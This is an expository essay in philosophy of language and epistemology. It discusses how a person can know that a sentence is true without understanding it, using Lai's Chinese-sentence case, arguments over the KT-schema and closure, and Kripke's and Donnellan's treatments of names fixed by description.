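# Knowing That a Claim Is True Without Understanding What It Says

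## The distinction and the terms needed to state it

A person can know that a sentence is true without understanding what it says, as ordinary cases show. This distinction interests philosophers of language, logicians and epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge), and it also comes up in arguments about whether computers understand the text they produce.

Jonny reads no Chinese. He finds a sentence in Chinese characters in a pub quiz book and asks his friend Chen about it. Chen is reliable, reads Chinese and has lived in Scotland. He tells Jonny that the sentence is true, and Jonny believes him, as he should. The sentence means that Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland, but Chen does not mention that. The next question in the book, written in English, is whether Glasgow is the capital of Scotland. Jonny confidently tells Chen that it is.

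The philosopher Lai (2021) devised the case. Jonny's mistake about Glasgow is plain ignorance of geography. Oddly, it persists even though a minute earlier he learned from an excellent source that a Chinese sentence that settles the question is true. He believes both that this sentence is true and that Glasgow is the capital. These beliefs cannot both be right, but he is not being careless, because he could not discover the conflict without a translation, however long he thought about it.

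### Sentence, proposition, truth value, testimony

Here, a sentence is a string of words in some language. Jonny can point to a sentence he cannot read, copy it out, recognise it if it appears again on a later page, and ask Chen about it.

A proposition is what a sentence says, and sentences in different languages can say the same thing. In the stock example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997), a German speaker who utters "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who utters "Snow is white" express the same proposition. A German and an Englishwoman who both think the earth is round share a belief, although each would put it in different words, so what they believe cannot be a sentence of German or of English. One sentence can also express different propositions, as when "I ski" is about John when John says it and about Mary when Mary says it.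 Philosophers disagree a good deal about what sort of thing a proposition is, but Jonny's case requires only that the line of Chinese in the quiz book and the English sentence "Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland" express the same one.

A claim's truth value is whether it is true or false. On the usual view, a sentence is true or false only because the proposition it expresses is. The truth of the Chinese sentence therefore depends on both what its characters mean in Chinese and which city is the capital of Scotland. If the same characters had meant that Glasgow is the capital, the sentence would be false, even though nothing in Scotland would be different. Chen knows both facts, concludes that the sentence is true, and tells Jonny so, but Jonny learns neither fact.

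Jonny gets the verdict by testimony, which in philosophy means one person telling another something, in court or out of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes a long dispute over when a hearer gains knowledge this way. Some philosophers hold that hearers need positive reasons to trust the speaker, and others that a reliable speaker is enough if there is no reason for distrust. They also disagree about whether the speaker must know the thing too. Jonny's case avoids these disputes because Chen knows what he is talking about and is reliable, and Jonny has reason to think so. Anyone who accepts that people learn things from each other should accept that Jonny has learned something.

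In the simplest kind of testimony, a speaker tells a hearer that something is so, and the hearer comes to believe it. Chen tells Jonny, in English, that a certain sentence is true. Jonny understands this remark, believes it, and now knows that the sentence is true, but nobody has told him anything about Edinburgh.

Jonny knows that the Chinese sentence is true, but not that Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland. The first is knowledge about a string of characters, and the second is knowledge about a city. Jonny can use what he knows to mark the sentence "true", bet on it, assure another reader of the book that it is correct, and infer that the book contains at least one true sentence. But he could not use it to address a letter to the Scottish government. Most Scots know which city is their capital but could not say whether the Chinese sentence is true.

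In everyday talk, people rarely distinguish knowing that a sentence is true from knowing the fact it states, because they mostly discuss sentences they understand. An English reader who learns that "Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland" is true also learns which city is the capital. Many philosophers have written as though the two kinds of knowledge were always the same, a thesis that Lai calls the KT-schema and rejects.

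### Four combinations

A person may understand a claim without knowing whether it is true, or know that it is true without understanding it. The logicians Gattinger and Wang start from this independence in *How to Agree without Understanding Each Other* (2019). This gives four cases, depending on whether the person understands the claim and whether they know if it is true.

| | Knows whether the sentence is true | Does not know whether it is true |
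|---|---|---|
| Understands the sentence | Chen, reading the Chinese sentence about Edinburgh | Anyone who knows what a prime number is, reading Goldbach's conjecture |
| Does not understand the sentence | Jonny, after Chen has vouched for the sentence | Jonny, before he asks Chen |

Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers, a prime being a number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide exactly. For example, 10 is 3 plus 7, and 28 is 5 plus 23. The German mathematician Christian Goldbach posed the problem in 1742, and according to a page on the astronomy blog Explaining Science (2019), nobody had proved or refuted the claim as of November 2026. A schoolchild can still understand it completely. With enough patience, she can test it on any even number, and she can explain that a single even number greater than 2 that is not the sum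 of two primes would show it to be false. But she does not know the claim's truth value, and neither does any mathematician alive.

Before he asks Chen, Jonny lacks both. He can guess that the sentence is in Chinese and that, since it is in a quiz book, it is probably a statement or a question. But he could not say what it is about.

Suppose Jonny had asked Chen what the sentence meant instead of whether it was true, and Chen had translated it but refused to say whether it was correct. Jonny would have understood the sentence without learning anything about Scotland. Because he thinks Glasgow is the capital, he would have taken the sentence to be false. He learns that Edinburgh is the capital only when he has both the translation and Chen's assurance that the sentence is true, in either order. Gattinger and Wang describe the same step. A speaker guarantees that a Chinese sentence is true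 and later explains that it means two particular things are both so, and the hearer then knows each of them. The guarantee was worth having, though the hearer could not use it until the explanation came.

A translation preserves a sentence's meaning as well as its truth value. Suppose Chen says that a Chinese sentence and the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" are either both true or both false. Jonny knows that Paris is the capital of France, so he can work out that the Chinese sentence is true, but he still has no idea what it means. He would be wrong to conclude that it was about France. Gattinger and Wang insist that knowing that two claims agree in truth value, however certain the agreement, is different from knowing that they have the same meaning.

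The grid simplifies by treating understanding as a matter of yes or no, when much of it is partial. Gattinger and Wang's example of a Chinese identity number illustrates this. Most foreigners could copy down 110105198002290022 without error but would see only a row of eighteen digits. Someone who knows that the first six digits encode a place of residence and the next eight a date of birth can read off that the holder was born on 29 February 1980. It takes more knowledge to see that the place is Chaoyang District in Beijing, and still more to see that the even digit in the second-to-last position marks the holder as a woman.

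Sentences in one's own language can be like this. A reader with no knowledge of finance can tell that "The bond is callable at par" ascribes a feature to a bond, but could not say what the bond's owner should worry about. Carter, Gordon and Grodniewicz, in *Understanding a Communicated Thought*, separate two abilities that the word "understands" covers. One is recognising what proposition an utterance expresses, which they call linguistic understanding. The other is grasping the proposition itself, which they think comes in degrees and can be rich or nearly absent. Jonny's trouble is only with the language, since he would have grasped the thought that Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland at once had the book put it in English. The reader of the bond sentence knows the English but grasps very little of the proposition.

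A listener can also understand a sentence as well as anyone and still miss what the speaker means by it on a given occasion. Gattinger and Wang remark that when a Chinese speaker answers a yes-or-no question with "we will think about it later", the answer is often no. These complications do not affect the clear cases. Jonny does not understand the Chinese at all, and the schoolchild understands Goldbach's conjecture well enough to say what it claims.

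### Understanding what a claim says and understanding why it is true

People also use "understand" in another sense. When they say that they know a scientific result but do not understand it, they often mean that they cannot explain it. Epistemologists who write about understanding mostly mean something like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) concentrates on how people understand the natural world and one another, and only occasionally discusses languages and concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* likewise puts linguistic understanding outside the mainstream of the field.

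An example from arithmetic shows the difference between the two uses. The running totals of the odd numbers, starting from 1, are 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, which are the square numbers. In general, the first n odd numbers always add up to n times n. A ten-year-old can understand that claim and check as many cases as she likes. If her teacher tells her that it never fails, she can know that too, but she may still have no idea why it holds.

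To see why, she can draw the squares in dots. One dot is a square of side 1. To turn a square of side n into a square of side n + 1, she adds a column of n dots down one side, a row of n dots along the bottom, and one more in the corner, which makes 2n + 1 new dots. That is 3 dots when n = 1, 5 when n = 2, and 7 when n = 3. Each step adds the next odd number and makes another square, so the total is always a square. Now she understands why the claim is true, but she understood what it said before she drew anything.

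Even professionals who have a proof may lack this second kind of understanding. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) discussed a batch of 372 mathematics papers that AI systems had produced, and wrote of the uses people might find for the new ideas "if and when" the relevant mathematicians came to understand them. Specialists could read what the theorems claimed but had not yet absorbed the ideas that made them true.

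This report is about understanding what a claim says, and it covers understanding why a claim is true only where the contrast is useful. Nobody can understand why a claim is true without understanding what it says. If someone asks Jonny why the Chinese sentence is true, the best he can offer is that Chen said it was. That is a reason to believe the sentence, but it doesn't explain how Edinburgh came to be the capital.

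Jonny's case leaves three questions open. The first is what he gains when Chen finally translates the sentence. He gets a right answer for the quiz, but philosophers disagree about whether understanding is itself a kind of knowledge, and about how much of it a person needs in order to know or believe what a sentence says. The second is how to describe his state of mind precisely. Standard epistemic logic, the formal logic of knowledge, does not distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing that it is true, and it cannot express that Jonny knows a sentence is true without knowing what it means. The third is whether a computer program that sorted true sentences from false ones with great accuracy, in both Chinese and English, would be in Chen's position or Jonny's. The best-known argument that it would be in Jonny's is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment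 about a man who follows rules to answer questions in Chinese that he does not understand.

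## Is knowing that "p" is true the same as knowing that p?

Jonny's case threatens the KT-schema, the thesis that, for any statement p, a person knows that p if and only if they know that "p" is true. On this thesis, Ann knows that snow is white exactly when she knows that "snow is white" is true. Lai remarks that philosophers have rarely argued for the schema, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to need an argument. The epistemologist Fred Dretske, for example, uses "knows Q" and "knows that Q is true" interchangeably when stating a principle about knowledge.

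A short argument makes the schema look trivial. It uses the T-schema, which the logician Alfred Tarski made famous: "p" is true if and only if p. It also uses closure, the principle that if people know some things, and know that something else follows from them, they know that too. For example, if Ann knows that today is Tuesday and that the museum shuts on Tuesdays, she knows that the museum is shut today. Now suppose Ann knows that "snow is white" is true. She also knows that if "snow is white" is true, then snow is white. By closure, she knows that snow is white. The same reasoning takes her from knowing that snow is white to knowing that "snow is white" is true.

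Lai accepts that whoever knows that p knows that "p" is true, but argues against the converse. The accepted half is plausible only if the quotation marks pick out the proposition a sentence expresses. If they pick out the sentence itself, this half is false too, because the Scots who read no Chinese know their capital without knowing that the Chinese sentence naming it is true. If they pick out a proposition, to know that "p" is true is to know, of a certain proposition, that it is true, however one identifies it. Jonny knows that the proposition in the quiz book is true, and he could identify it as "whatever that line of Chinese says".

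### A truth that nobody knows

Lai's main argument is that the KT-schema leads to a contradiction. Lai assumes that there are truths nobody knows, which is hard to deny because the number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he died was either odd or even, and nobody knows which. Lai also assumes that nobody can know a falsehood. Most philosophers take this for granted, though a few now hold that a person can know something that is only close to the truth.

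*Proof That Knowledge Entails Truth* defends the orthodox view with the following argument. Suppose someone knew that Glasgow is the capital of Scotland, although it is not. Then they would know whether it is the capital. But since it is not, anyone who knows whether it is the capital knows that it is not. So this person would know both that Glasgow is the capital and that it isn't, which is impossible.

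Let Σ be a truth that nobody knows, and let Φ be the claim that Σ is an unknown truth. Suppose first that somebody knows Φ.

1. Ann knows that Σ is an unknown truth.
2. So Ann knows that Σ is true, and she knows that nobody knows Σ.
3. By the KT-schema, because Ann knows that Σ is true, she knows Σ.
4. So somebody knows Σ, which makes Φ false.
5. Nobody can know a falsehood, so Ann does not know Φ, which contradicts step 1.

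Suppose instead that nobody knows Φ.

1. Nobody knows that Σ is an unknown truth.
2. Lai introduced "Σ" as a name for an unknown truth.
3. Lai knows what he stipulated, so he knows that Σ is true and that nobody knows Σ.
4. That is what Φ claims, so Lai knows Φ, which contradicts step 1.

The second list does not rely on the KT-schema, as Lai concedes. If the second list works, it establishes that somebody does know Φ. The first list shows that nobody could know Φ if the KT-schema were true. Without the schema, the first list cannot get past step 2, and Ann can know that Σ is true without knowing Σ.

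Lai defends step 1 of the first list against the possible objection that it is absurd, because Ann could hardly know that a particular truth is unknown without knowing the truth herself. He answers that people often know things about propositions they do not know. A student can know that a certain philosophical thesis is famous without having read it, and a reader can know who wrote the last proposition in a book before getting that far. In the same way, a person can know that a proposition is true without knowing the proposition itself.

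### Whether the stipulation works

The argument therefore depends on whether Lai can know that Σ is true by having introduced the name that way. The KT-schema leads to trouble only when somebody knows of a particular proposition that it is true, so the name has to attach to one. Knowing that there are unknown truths is not enough. A person who buys a raffle ticket knows that some ticket will win without knowing which one. Lai overlooks this when he says that, given the KT-schema, nobody could know that unknown truths exist.

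Breckenridge and Magidor, in *Arbitrary Reference*, hold that such names do refer to particular things. When a mathematician says "let n be an arbitrary number", they think that "n" refers to an ordinary number, such as 58, although nobody can know which. The mathematician knows only trivial things about n, such as that n is n, or that "n" refers to n. Their main argument is that people reason with such letters as if they were names, and the reasoning is good. The drawback is that, on this view, what a word refers to no longer depends only on how people use it. In "Let Pierre be an arbitrary Frenchman", "Pierre" could refer to Jacques Chirac in one possible world and Nicolas Sarkozy in another, even if nothing else differed between the two worlds.

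If Breckenridge and Magidor are right, "Σ" names a particular unknown truth and Lai's argument succeeds. But Haze (2016), in *A Counterexample to the Breckenridge-Magidor Account of Instantial Reasoning*, describes a case that looks very much like Lai's. Suppose that all the objects nobody ever refers to are white, and that at least one such object exists. It follows that there is a white object. The natural way to show this is to say "let O be an object that nobody ever refers to" and observe that O is white. The reasoning is fine, but "O" cannot refer to such an object, because then somebody would have referred to it. Haze concludes that letters used this way do not name particular things.

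A defender of the KT-schema can say that "let Σ be an unknown truth" defeats itself, as Haze's stipulation does. On the schema, anyone who named such a truth and thereby knew it to be true would know it, so it would no longer be unknown. Breckenridge and Magidor allow that some stipulations fail, so even their view does not guarantee that this one succeeds. Breckenridge later gave up the joint account in *Existential Instantiation, Arbitrary Reference and Supposition*, arguing that the letter refers only to something that is supposedly of the right kind. On that view, Lai supposes that Σ is an unknown truth but does not thereby know that it is one.

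So the second list of steps is shaky. Goldbach's conjecture is a better example because it involves no arbitrary choice. Either the conjecture or its denial is true, at least on the standard view of logic. The name Γ can stand for whichever is true. It picks out one proposition just as "the oldest tree in Norway" picks out one tree, even for people who have never been there. Anyone who has read about the conjecture knows that Γ is true and that nobody has worked out which of the two it is. By the KT-schema, every such reader would know Γ, and so would know the answer to a question that no mathematician has settled.

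The defender could also reply that the schema covers only propositions that somebody has spelled out, which would exclude both Σ and Γ. In "Ann knows that Γ is true", the letter Γ is a name, but what follows "knows that" in "Ann knows that p" has to be a whole sentence. "Ann knows that Γ" is as ungrammatical as "Ann knows that Norway". Lai anticipates this objection and answers it with a series of cases in which the person has more and more of the proposition in view.

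### A textbook, a quiz book and an exam paper

In the first case, a reliable maths teacher tells you that every proposition in your textbook is true. The book is a classic, and others have checked it carefully. You believe her, so you know that every proposition in it is true, including the last one. You have never turned to the last page, so you have no idea what that proposition is. When you do turn to it, you will find a formula that means nothing to you.

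This case has the same weakness as Σ, since "the last proposition in the book" is only a description. Jonny's case avoids it because he has the whole Chinese sentence in front of him. He knows that the sentence is true but can't understand it. Lai also reverses the roles, so that Jonny assures Chen, who reads no English and has never heard of Edinburgh, that the English sentence is true. This version is stronger in one respect, because Jonny lacked only a translation, whereas Chen would have learned of a new city if he had understood the sentence.

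Maria understands more than either of them. On a logic exam, she has to pick the only true statement out of three. She knows that A and B are false. Option C reads "P is contraposed to Q", and she has forgotten what "contraposed" means, but she correctly picks C by elimination. Two statements are contraposed when one has the form "if A, then B" and the other the form "if not B, then not A", like "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "if the street is not wet, it is not raining". Such statements are always true together or false together, so "P and not Q" must be false. But when someone asks Maria afterwards whether "P and not Q" is true, she says she thinks it is.

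Maria knows that option C is true, as long as she can trust that the examiners didn't misprint the question. Lai denies that she knows that P is contraposed to Q, because nobody who knew that could accept P and reject Q without seeing a problem. This is the least convincing of the cases. People often fail to see what follows from things they know, so a wrong answer about "P and not Q" is not conclusive. The better evidence is that Maria has forgotten what "contraposed" means. If someone reminded her of the definition, she would correct herself at once, without learning any more about P and Q. Still, a reader could reasonably say that she half knows the claim, and Lai does not try to say how much understanding is enough.

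### An objection from Fitch

In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that makes trouble for anyone who talks about knowing unknown truths. Lai considers an objection modelled on it. Write K for "somebody knows that", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". Then the starting point of Lai's first list, that somebody knows Σ to be an unknown truth, seems to be:

1. K(Σ ∧ ¬KΣ): somebody knows that Σ and that nobody knows that Σ.
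2. KΣ ∧ K¬KΣ: anyone who knows two things together knows each of them.
3. KΣ ∧ ¬KΣ: nobody can know a falsehood, so if somebody knows that nobody knows Σ, then nobody knows Σ.

The proof ends in a contradiction without using the KT-schema. If Lai's starting point was already contradictory, the schema is not the source of the contradiction.

Lai replies that line 1 misstates what Ann knows. She knows that Σ is *true*, which can be written True(Σ), so the first line should be K(True(Σ) ∧ ¬KΣ). This implies K True(Σ) and ¬KΣ, which means that somebody knows that Σ is true and nobody knows Σ. These don't contradict each other, just as Jonny can know that a sentence is true without knowing what it says. To get from K True(Σ) to KΣ, the objector would have to use the KT-schema, which is in dispute.

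The objector can use the T-schema to restore the contradiction. Ann surely knows that if Σ is true, then Σ. She also knows that Σ is true, so by closure she knows Σ. Lai replies that closure needs restricting. He adds that if this reasoning were sound, a similar proof would show that there are no unknown truths. Lai overstates the result, because his proof also assumes that somebody knows of a particular truth that nobody knows it. The objector can give up that assumption and still hold that there are unknown truths. Giving it up is harder for Γ, though, because people who have read about Goldbach's conjecture do seem to know that Γ is true and that nobody knows which proposition it is.

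### Repairing closure

Lai offers two restricted principles. The first, competent deduction closure, covers only conclusions that people actually draw: if someone knows that p, and comes to believe q by competently deducing it from p, then they know q. Jonny knows that the Chinese sentence is true, but he never deduces from this that Edinburgh is the capital, and he still believes that Glasgow is. The principle therefore does not imply that he knows Edinburgh is the capital. This fits the orthodox view, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, that people can know only what they believe.

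Lai has some doubts about this because he suspects that people can believe things they do not understand. A mother tells her small son Tim that he will find his soulmate. Tim trusts her and keeps repeating it without knowing what a soulmate is. At twenty he falls in love with Mary, looks up the word, and tells her that he has always believed he would find his soulmate. Lai thinks Tim may well be right about that. If so, perhaps Jonny also believes what the Chinese sentence says, without understanding it, once Chen has vouched for it.

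The second principle, content-understanding closure, deals with this by adding a condition. A person who competently deduces q from something they know thereby knows q, provided that they understand q. Jonny does not understand the Chinese sentence, so even if he has some dim belief in what it says, he does not know it.

The added condition needs rewording to rule out Jonny. Taken literally, it requires him to understand the proposition that Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland, and he does. It would have to require him to understand the proposition *as the Chinese sentence expresses it*. The current wording does rule out Chen in the reversed case, because Chen has never heard of Edinburgh.

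Closure may not have been at fault. Even the unrestricted version requires a person to know that p implies q, so Jonny would have to know that if this line of Chinese is true, then Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland. Knowing that takes a translation, which Chen did not give him. The T-schema seems to provide this knowledge without a translation because the usual examples quote an English sentence and then use the same sentence, and their readers know English.

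Another definition of truth, which *Against Disquotation* attributes to one school of thought, makes this easier to see. On this definition, a sentence is true if and only if it expresses a true proposition. Jonny can know that this holds for every sentence. But when he applies it to the Chinese sentence, he can conclude only that the sentence expresses a truth, which he already knew. So the short argument for the KT-schema works, but only for sentences that a person understands.

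### Truth plus content

Lai proposes that a person who knows that p knows not only that "p" is true but also what its content is, which requires understanding it. This is an account of what people know, and it doesn't explain what makes a belief count as knowledge, such as good evidence or a reliable source.

The two parts have to be connected. Jonny knows that the sentence is true and grasps its content, but he does not know that the sentence has that content. Lai says that the two parts may overlap, and Jonny's case suggests that they must.

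Azzouni (2025), in *Use and Mention with Respect to "Know", "Believe", "Evidence", "Justification", "Hypothesis", and So On*, defends a rival account. He argues that people know facts, and that propositions are only a means of describing those facts. For example, when a cat called Gravy scratches at a cabinet door, her owner might tell a guest that Gravy knows the cat food is in there. The owner can add, without contradiction, that Gravy does not know what a cabinet is. This would be odd to say if knowing that p required understanding the proposition that p.

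Azzouni's account also handles Jonny well. Gravy has no words for the cat food or the cabinet, but she is in touch with where the food is and acts on it. Jonny has the words on the page, but nothing he can do with them depends on anything in Scotland. The account also fits the Scot who knows her capital and has never seen a Chinese sentence. Gravy is a difficulty for Lai if his "content" means the proposition that a sentence expresses, but if it can mean any grasp of how things are, his account is close to Azzouni's.

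Lai also infers from the content half of his account that knowing that p may come in degrees, because understanding does. Most epistemologists think that you either know that the bond is callable at par or you don't. One of their reasons is that a proposition is simply true or false, so its truth can't be known more or less well. But this reason fails if people also know a proposition's content, because a bond trader understands that sentence about the bond far better than a trainee does. Carter and colleagues group understanding a proposition with understanding a thing or a subject, such as a city or a period of history, which people clearly do to different degrees.

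This does not show that knowledge itself comes in degrees. Getting a driving licence requires good enough eyesight and enough marks on a test. Both come in degrees, but a person either has a licence or doesn't. Lai recognised this gap at the time, and claimed only that his account removed one argument against graded knowledge. In *Epistemic Gradualism's Argument from Components* (2023), he criticised philosophers who infer that knowledge comes in degrees from the fact that its ingredients do. He argued that they need to add that there is no sharp line between knowing and not knowing, so that knowledge forms a spectrum.

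### Knowing a proposition under a label

A defender of the KT-schema can accept everything so far about what Jonny cannot do and still insist that he knows the proposition, under the unhelpful label "what that line of Chinese says".

A common view of knowledge allows this. Soames (2005), in *Kripke on Epistemic and Metaphysical Possibility*, sets out its assumptions, which are that to know something is to stand in a relation to a proposition, and that to report that someone knows that S is to report that they stand in that relation to the proposition S expresses. These assumptions place no condition on which sentence the person has in mind. So if Jonny stands in the knowing relation to the proposition in the quiz book, the report "Jonny knows that Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland" is true, even though he would deny it.

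Philosophers have accepted similarly absurd-sounding results elsewhere. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for the planet Venus. Soames thinks that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" expresses only the proposition that Venus is identical to itself, which anyone can know without looking at the sky. On this view, people who had no idea that the evening star was the morning star already knew this proposition, because they knew that Hesperus is Hesperus. They did not recognise it when it was expressed as "Hesperus is Phosphorus".

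Ordinary talk gives the label view some support. People say "I know that E = mc², but I don't know what it means", and Azzouni thinks that this can be acceptable if the speaker has realised that the equation is true and not merely memorised it. But Azzouni also notes that it is natural to protest that such a person does not really know that E = mc². Ginet (2010), in *Reply to Comesaña*, describes a related difference between "believe" and "understand". A Scot who believes that Edinburgh is the capital believes what the Chinese sentence says, because what it says is the same however anyone describes it, but she does not understand what it says. The words "what it says" work differently in the two cases, so an argument should not depend much on whether Jonny "knows what the sentence says".

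The label view needs a way to get from Jonny's attitude toward a sentence to knowledge of the proposition it expresses. *Soames on Kripke* discusses one principle that philosophers have proposed for this, which is roughly that a person who understands a sentence and is disposed to accept it believes the proposition it expresses. Soames thinks even this is too generous. But the principle covers only people who understand the sentence, and Jonny does not, so it gives no reason to think that he believes the proposition, let alone knows it. Schwarz makes a similar point about someone who stipulates that "Lee" names the youngest spy. Whether that person knows anything about Lee himself depends on how one interprets reports of knowledge, and the stipulation cannot settle that.

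The strongest reason to reject the label view is that it counts people as knowing too much. If knowing a proposition to be true under any label is enough for knowing it, then everyone who has read about Goldbach's conjecture knows Γ, and so knows either the conjecture or its denial. Soames jokes that students who hear of a similar trick with names will answer "Who did such and such?" with a name they have just stipulated to stand for whoever did it. An examiner would give them no marks, and mathematicians would not consider Goldbach's question answered just because somebody had named the answer.

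## Names fixed by description, and a two-dimensional model

In some cases, though, people seem to learn a fact about a thing just by naming it. The philosopher Kripke described two such cases in *Naming and Necessity* while arguing that names work differently from descriptions.

A truth is contingent if it might have been false. It is contingent that Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland, because the Scots might have chosen another city. A truth is a priori if people can know it without observation or experiment, as they can know that 2 plus 2 is 4. A possible world is a complete way things might be, and a rigid designator is an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible world. "Nine" is rigid, but "the number of planets" is not, because there might have been more or fewer planets. Kripke holds that ordinary names are rigid. Someone other than Richard Nixon might have been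 President of the United States in 1970, but nobody else could have been Nixon.

### A stick in Paris and an unseen planet

Suppose someone decides that one metre will be the length of a particular stick in Paris at a particular moment. He then knows, without measuring anything, that the stick is one metre long at that moment. But this truth is contingent, since the stick would have been longer if someone had heated it beforehand. According to Kripke, the definer uses the stick to pick out a certain length, rather than making "one metre" mean "the length of the stick". The term names that length even when people talk about situations in which the stick is longer or shorter.

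In the other case, the astronomer Leverrier worked out in 1846, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, that an unknown planet was disturbing it. Suppose he introduced "Neptune" as a name for whatever planet was disturbing Uranus. He then seems to have known, before anyone had seen the planet, that Neptune disturbs Uranus. That truth is contingent too, because something might have knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, and then it would not have disturbed Uranus.

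Leverrier could not be sure that a planet was disturbing Uranus. He also postulated a planet called Vulcan, which turned out not to exist (Ruffino 2016, *Superficially and Deeply Contingent A Priori Truths*). So strictly, he knew from the naming alone only that if exactly one planet disturbs Uranus, Neptune does. The condition makes this knowledge safer but not much less strange, because finding out what a particular planet does to its neighbours normally takes telescopes or long calculations.

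*Semantic Stipulation and Knowledge De Re* points out that the method used for planets would apparently also let someone know who the next president of the United States will be. Kripke himself had doubts, because he thought it plausible that, in some sense, a person who merely fixes a system of measurement learns no new fact about the world. But he did not know how to restate the old view that people can know only necessary truths a priori so that it would survive his examples.

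### Donnellan's answer

Keith Donnellan's *The Contingent A Priori and Rigid Designators* (1977) answers the puzzle by distinguishing knowing that a sentence expresses a truth from knowing the truth it expresses. Leverrier knows that "Neptune disturbs Uranus" expresses a truth, provided the planet exists, because he stipulated that the name refers to whatever planet disturbs Uranus. But his stipulation alone does not give him knowledge of that truth, which is about one particular planet.

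García-Carpintero's *Singular Thought and the Contingent A Priori* describes two people to whom Donnellan compared the namer. One, like Jonny, has a reliable speaker's word that an utterance in a language he does not know is true. The other accepts on trust a remark containing a word such as "that" or "he" without knowing what the speaker was referring to. If a friend says "That coat is mine" while you are looking the other way, you may know that she has said something true without knowing which coat is hers.

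These comparisons support the claim that someone can have one of the two kinds of knowledge without the other. To show that this is true of the namer, Donnellan needed cases in which someone has the name and still lacks the knowledge. Rufino (2021), the same author as Ruffino, quotes two in *Fixação de referência descritiva e privilégios epistêmicos*. In the first, people in 1977 use "Newman 1" as a name for the first child born in the twenty-first century. When the child is born, his parents call him John. Donnellan thought it would be outrageous for the namers to claim that they had known, some twenty-five years before John's birth, that he would be the century's first child.

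In the second case, the inhabitants of Neptune, who call their planet "Enutpen", watch Leverrier perform his naming. They know that Enutpen disturbs Uranus, but Donnellan thinks they would be wrong to conclude that Leverrier now knows this too. Both cases rely on a rough principle that if someone knows something about an object, other people who know the relevant facts should be able to report that knowledge truly using their own name for the object. Leverrier's supposed knowledge does not meet this condition.

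But so does some knowledge that nobody doubts. The Babylonians, who did not know that Hesperus and Phosphorus were both Venus, knew that Hesperus was the first body to appear in the evening sky. They would have denied this of Phosphorus, but it still seems fair to report that they knew it of Venus. According to Rufino, Robin Jeshion argues that the Neptunians' reluctance may have the same source. Leverrier and the Neptunians think of the same planet in different ways, which could make the report sound wrong even if he has the knowledge.

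García-Carpintero adds that a true report can suggest a thought the person never had. In an example he takes from James Pryor, a music professor tells a dark, crowded auditorium that he wants all the sisters present to clap on the third beat. A woman who was listening to her iPod asks what is going on, and her neighbour says "He wants you to clap on the third beat". The neighbour is right, but the professor has never had a thought about this woman in particular.

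So the argument cannot rest on the principle about reports, but the Newman 1 case still has some force without it. The people who coined the name in 1977 could not have told any expectant mother anything about her baby.

### Whether the namer understands his own sentence

Jeshion's more damaging objection is that Leverrier, unlike the people in the comparison cases, seems to understand his sentence, "Neptune disturbs Uranus". He introduced the name, knows the rule for using it, and has forgotten nothing. Jonny does not understand the Chinese sentence, and the person who was looking the other way does not know which coat "that one" refers to. García-Carpintero agrees that this difference makes the foreign sentence a poor model for the name. Anyone who treats the two as alike has to explain how a competent speaker can know that his own sentence is true without knowing that what it says is so.

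Jeshion presses the point with five claims, each of which has some appeal:

1. A person can introduce a name by stipulating that it refers to whatever fits a certain description.
2. A name contributes nothing to what a sentence says except the thing it names.
3. Such a stipulation does not by itself enable the namer to have beliefs about that particular thing.
4. Anyone who understands the words of a sentence, and knows the relevant facts about the context, is able to believe what it says.
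5. The namer understands the sentence "Neptune disturbs Uranus, if any one planet does", and knows the relevant facts about the context.

These claims cannot all be true. If "Neptune" contributes only the planet, what the sentence says is about that planet in particular. Leverrier understands the sentence, so he can believe what it says, and that belief is about the planet. But he could reach this belief only through his stipulation, which is not supposed to be enough for a belief about the planet.

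Jeshion holds that stipulation can yield beliefs about the thing named. On her view, Leverrier's sentence expresses a single contingent truth about Neptune, which he knows a priori, as Kripke's discussion suggests.

The English philosopher Gareth Evans disagreed with the claim that a name contributes only its bearer. He thought that a few names, which he called descriptive names, keep the content of the description that introduced them. His example was "Let us call whoever invented the zip 'Julius'", a stipulation that Chrisley discusses at length in *Singular Terms and Reference*. On his view, when the namer knows that Julius invented the zip, he knows the general fact that if one person invented the zip, that person did. Leverrier likewise knows that if one planet disturbs Uranus, that planet disturbs Uranus. He can know this without observation, and it is not a discovery about any particular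 planet.

The difficulty for Evans is that "Julius" is also rigid. If you had invented the zip, you would not have been Julius. So "Julius invented the zip" is false in some possible worlds, while "whoever invented the zip invented the zip" is true in every world where exactly one person did. Evans replied that two sentences can give the same information while differing in this way. Ruffino reports Evans's comparison of "John is as tall as John" with "John is as tall as himself". These sentences ascribe different properties to John, since everyone is as tall as himself but most people are not as tall as John. Yet nobody learns more about John from one sentence than from the other.

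Evans called a truth superficially contingent if it is false in some possible world, and deeply contingent if understanding the sentence that states it does not guarantee that something in the world makes it true. "Neptune disturbs Uranus, if any one planet does" is superficially but not deeply contingent, which on Evans's view is why it was so easy to know.

Ruffino objects that Evans's solution depends on a controversial separation of the information in a sentence from its truth or falsity across possible worlds. He also discusses an example from Timothy Williamson, "There is at least one believer". Anyone who believes this makes it true by believing it, so they need no evidence. The sentence is contingent, since there might have been no believers, and it contains no name. So even if Evans is right about "Neptune", easy knowledge of contingent truths does not always come from naming.

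The case of Vulcan supports Evans's view. Astronomers could discuss whether Vulcan disturbed Mercury and understand each other, although there was no such planet. This is hard to explain if a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence says. But Smit and Heylen (2024), in *Against Descriptive Names*, argue that philosophers should not treat names like "Neptune" and "Vulcan" as a separate class.

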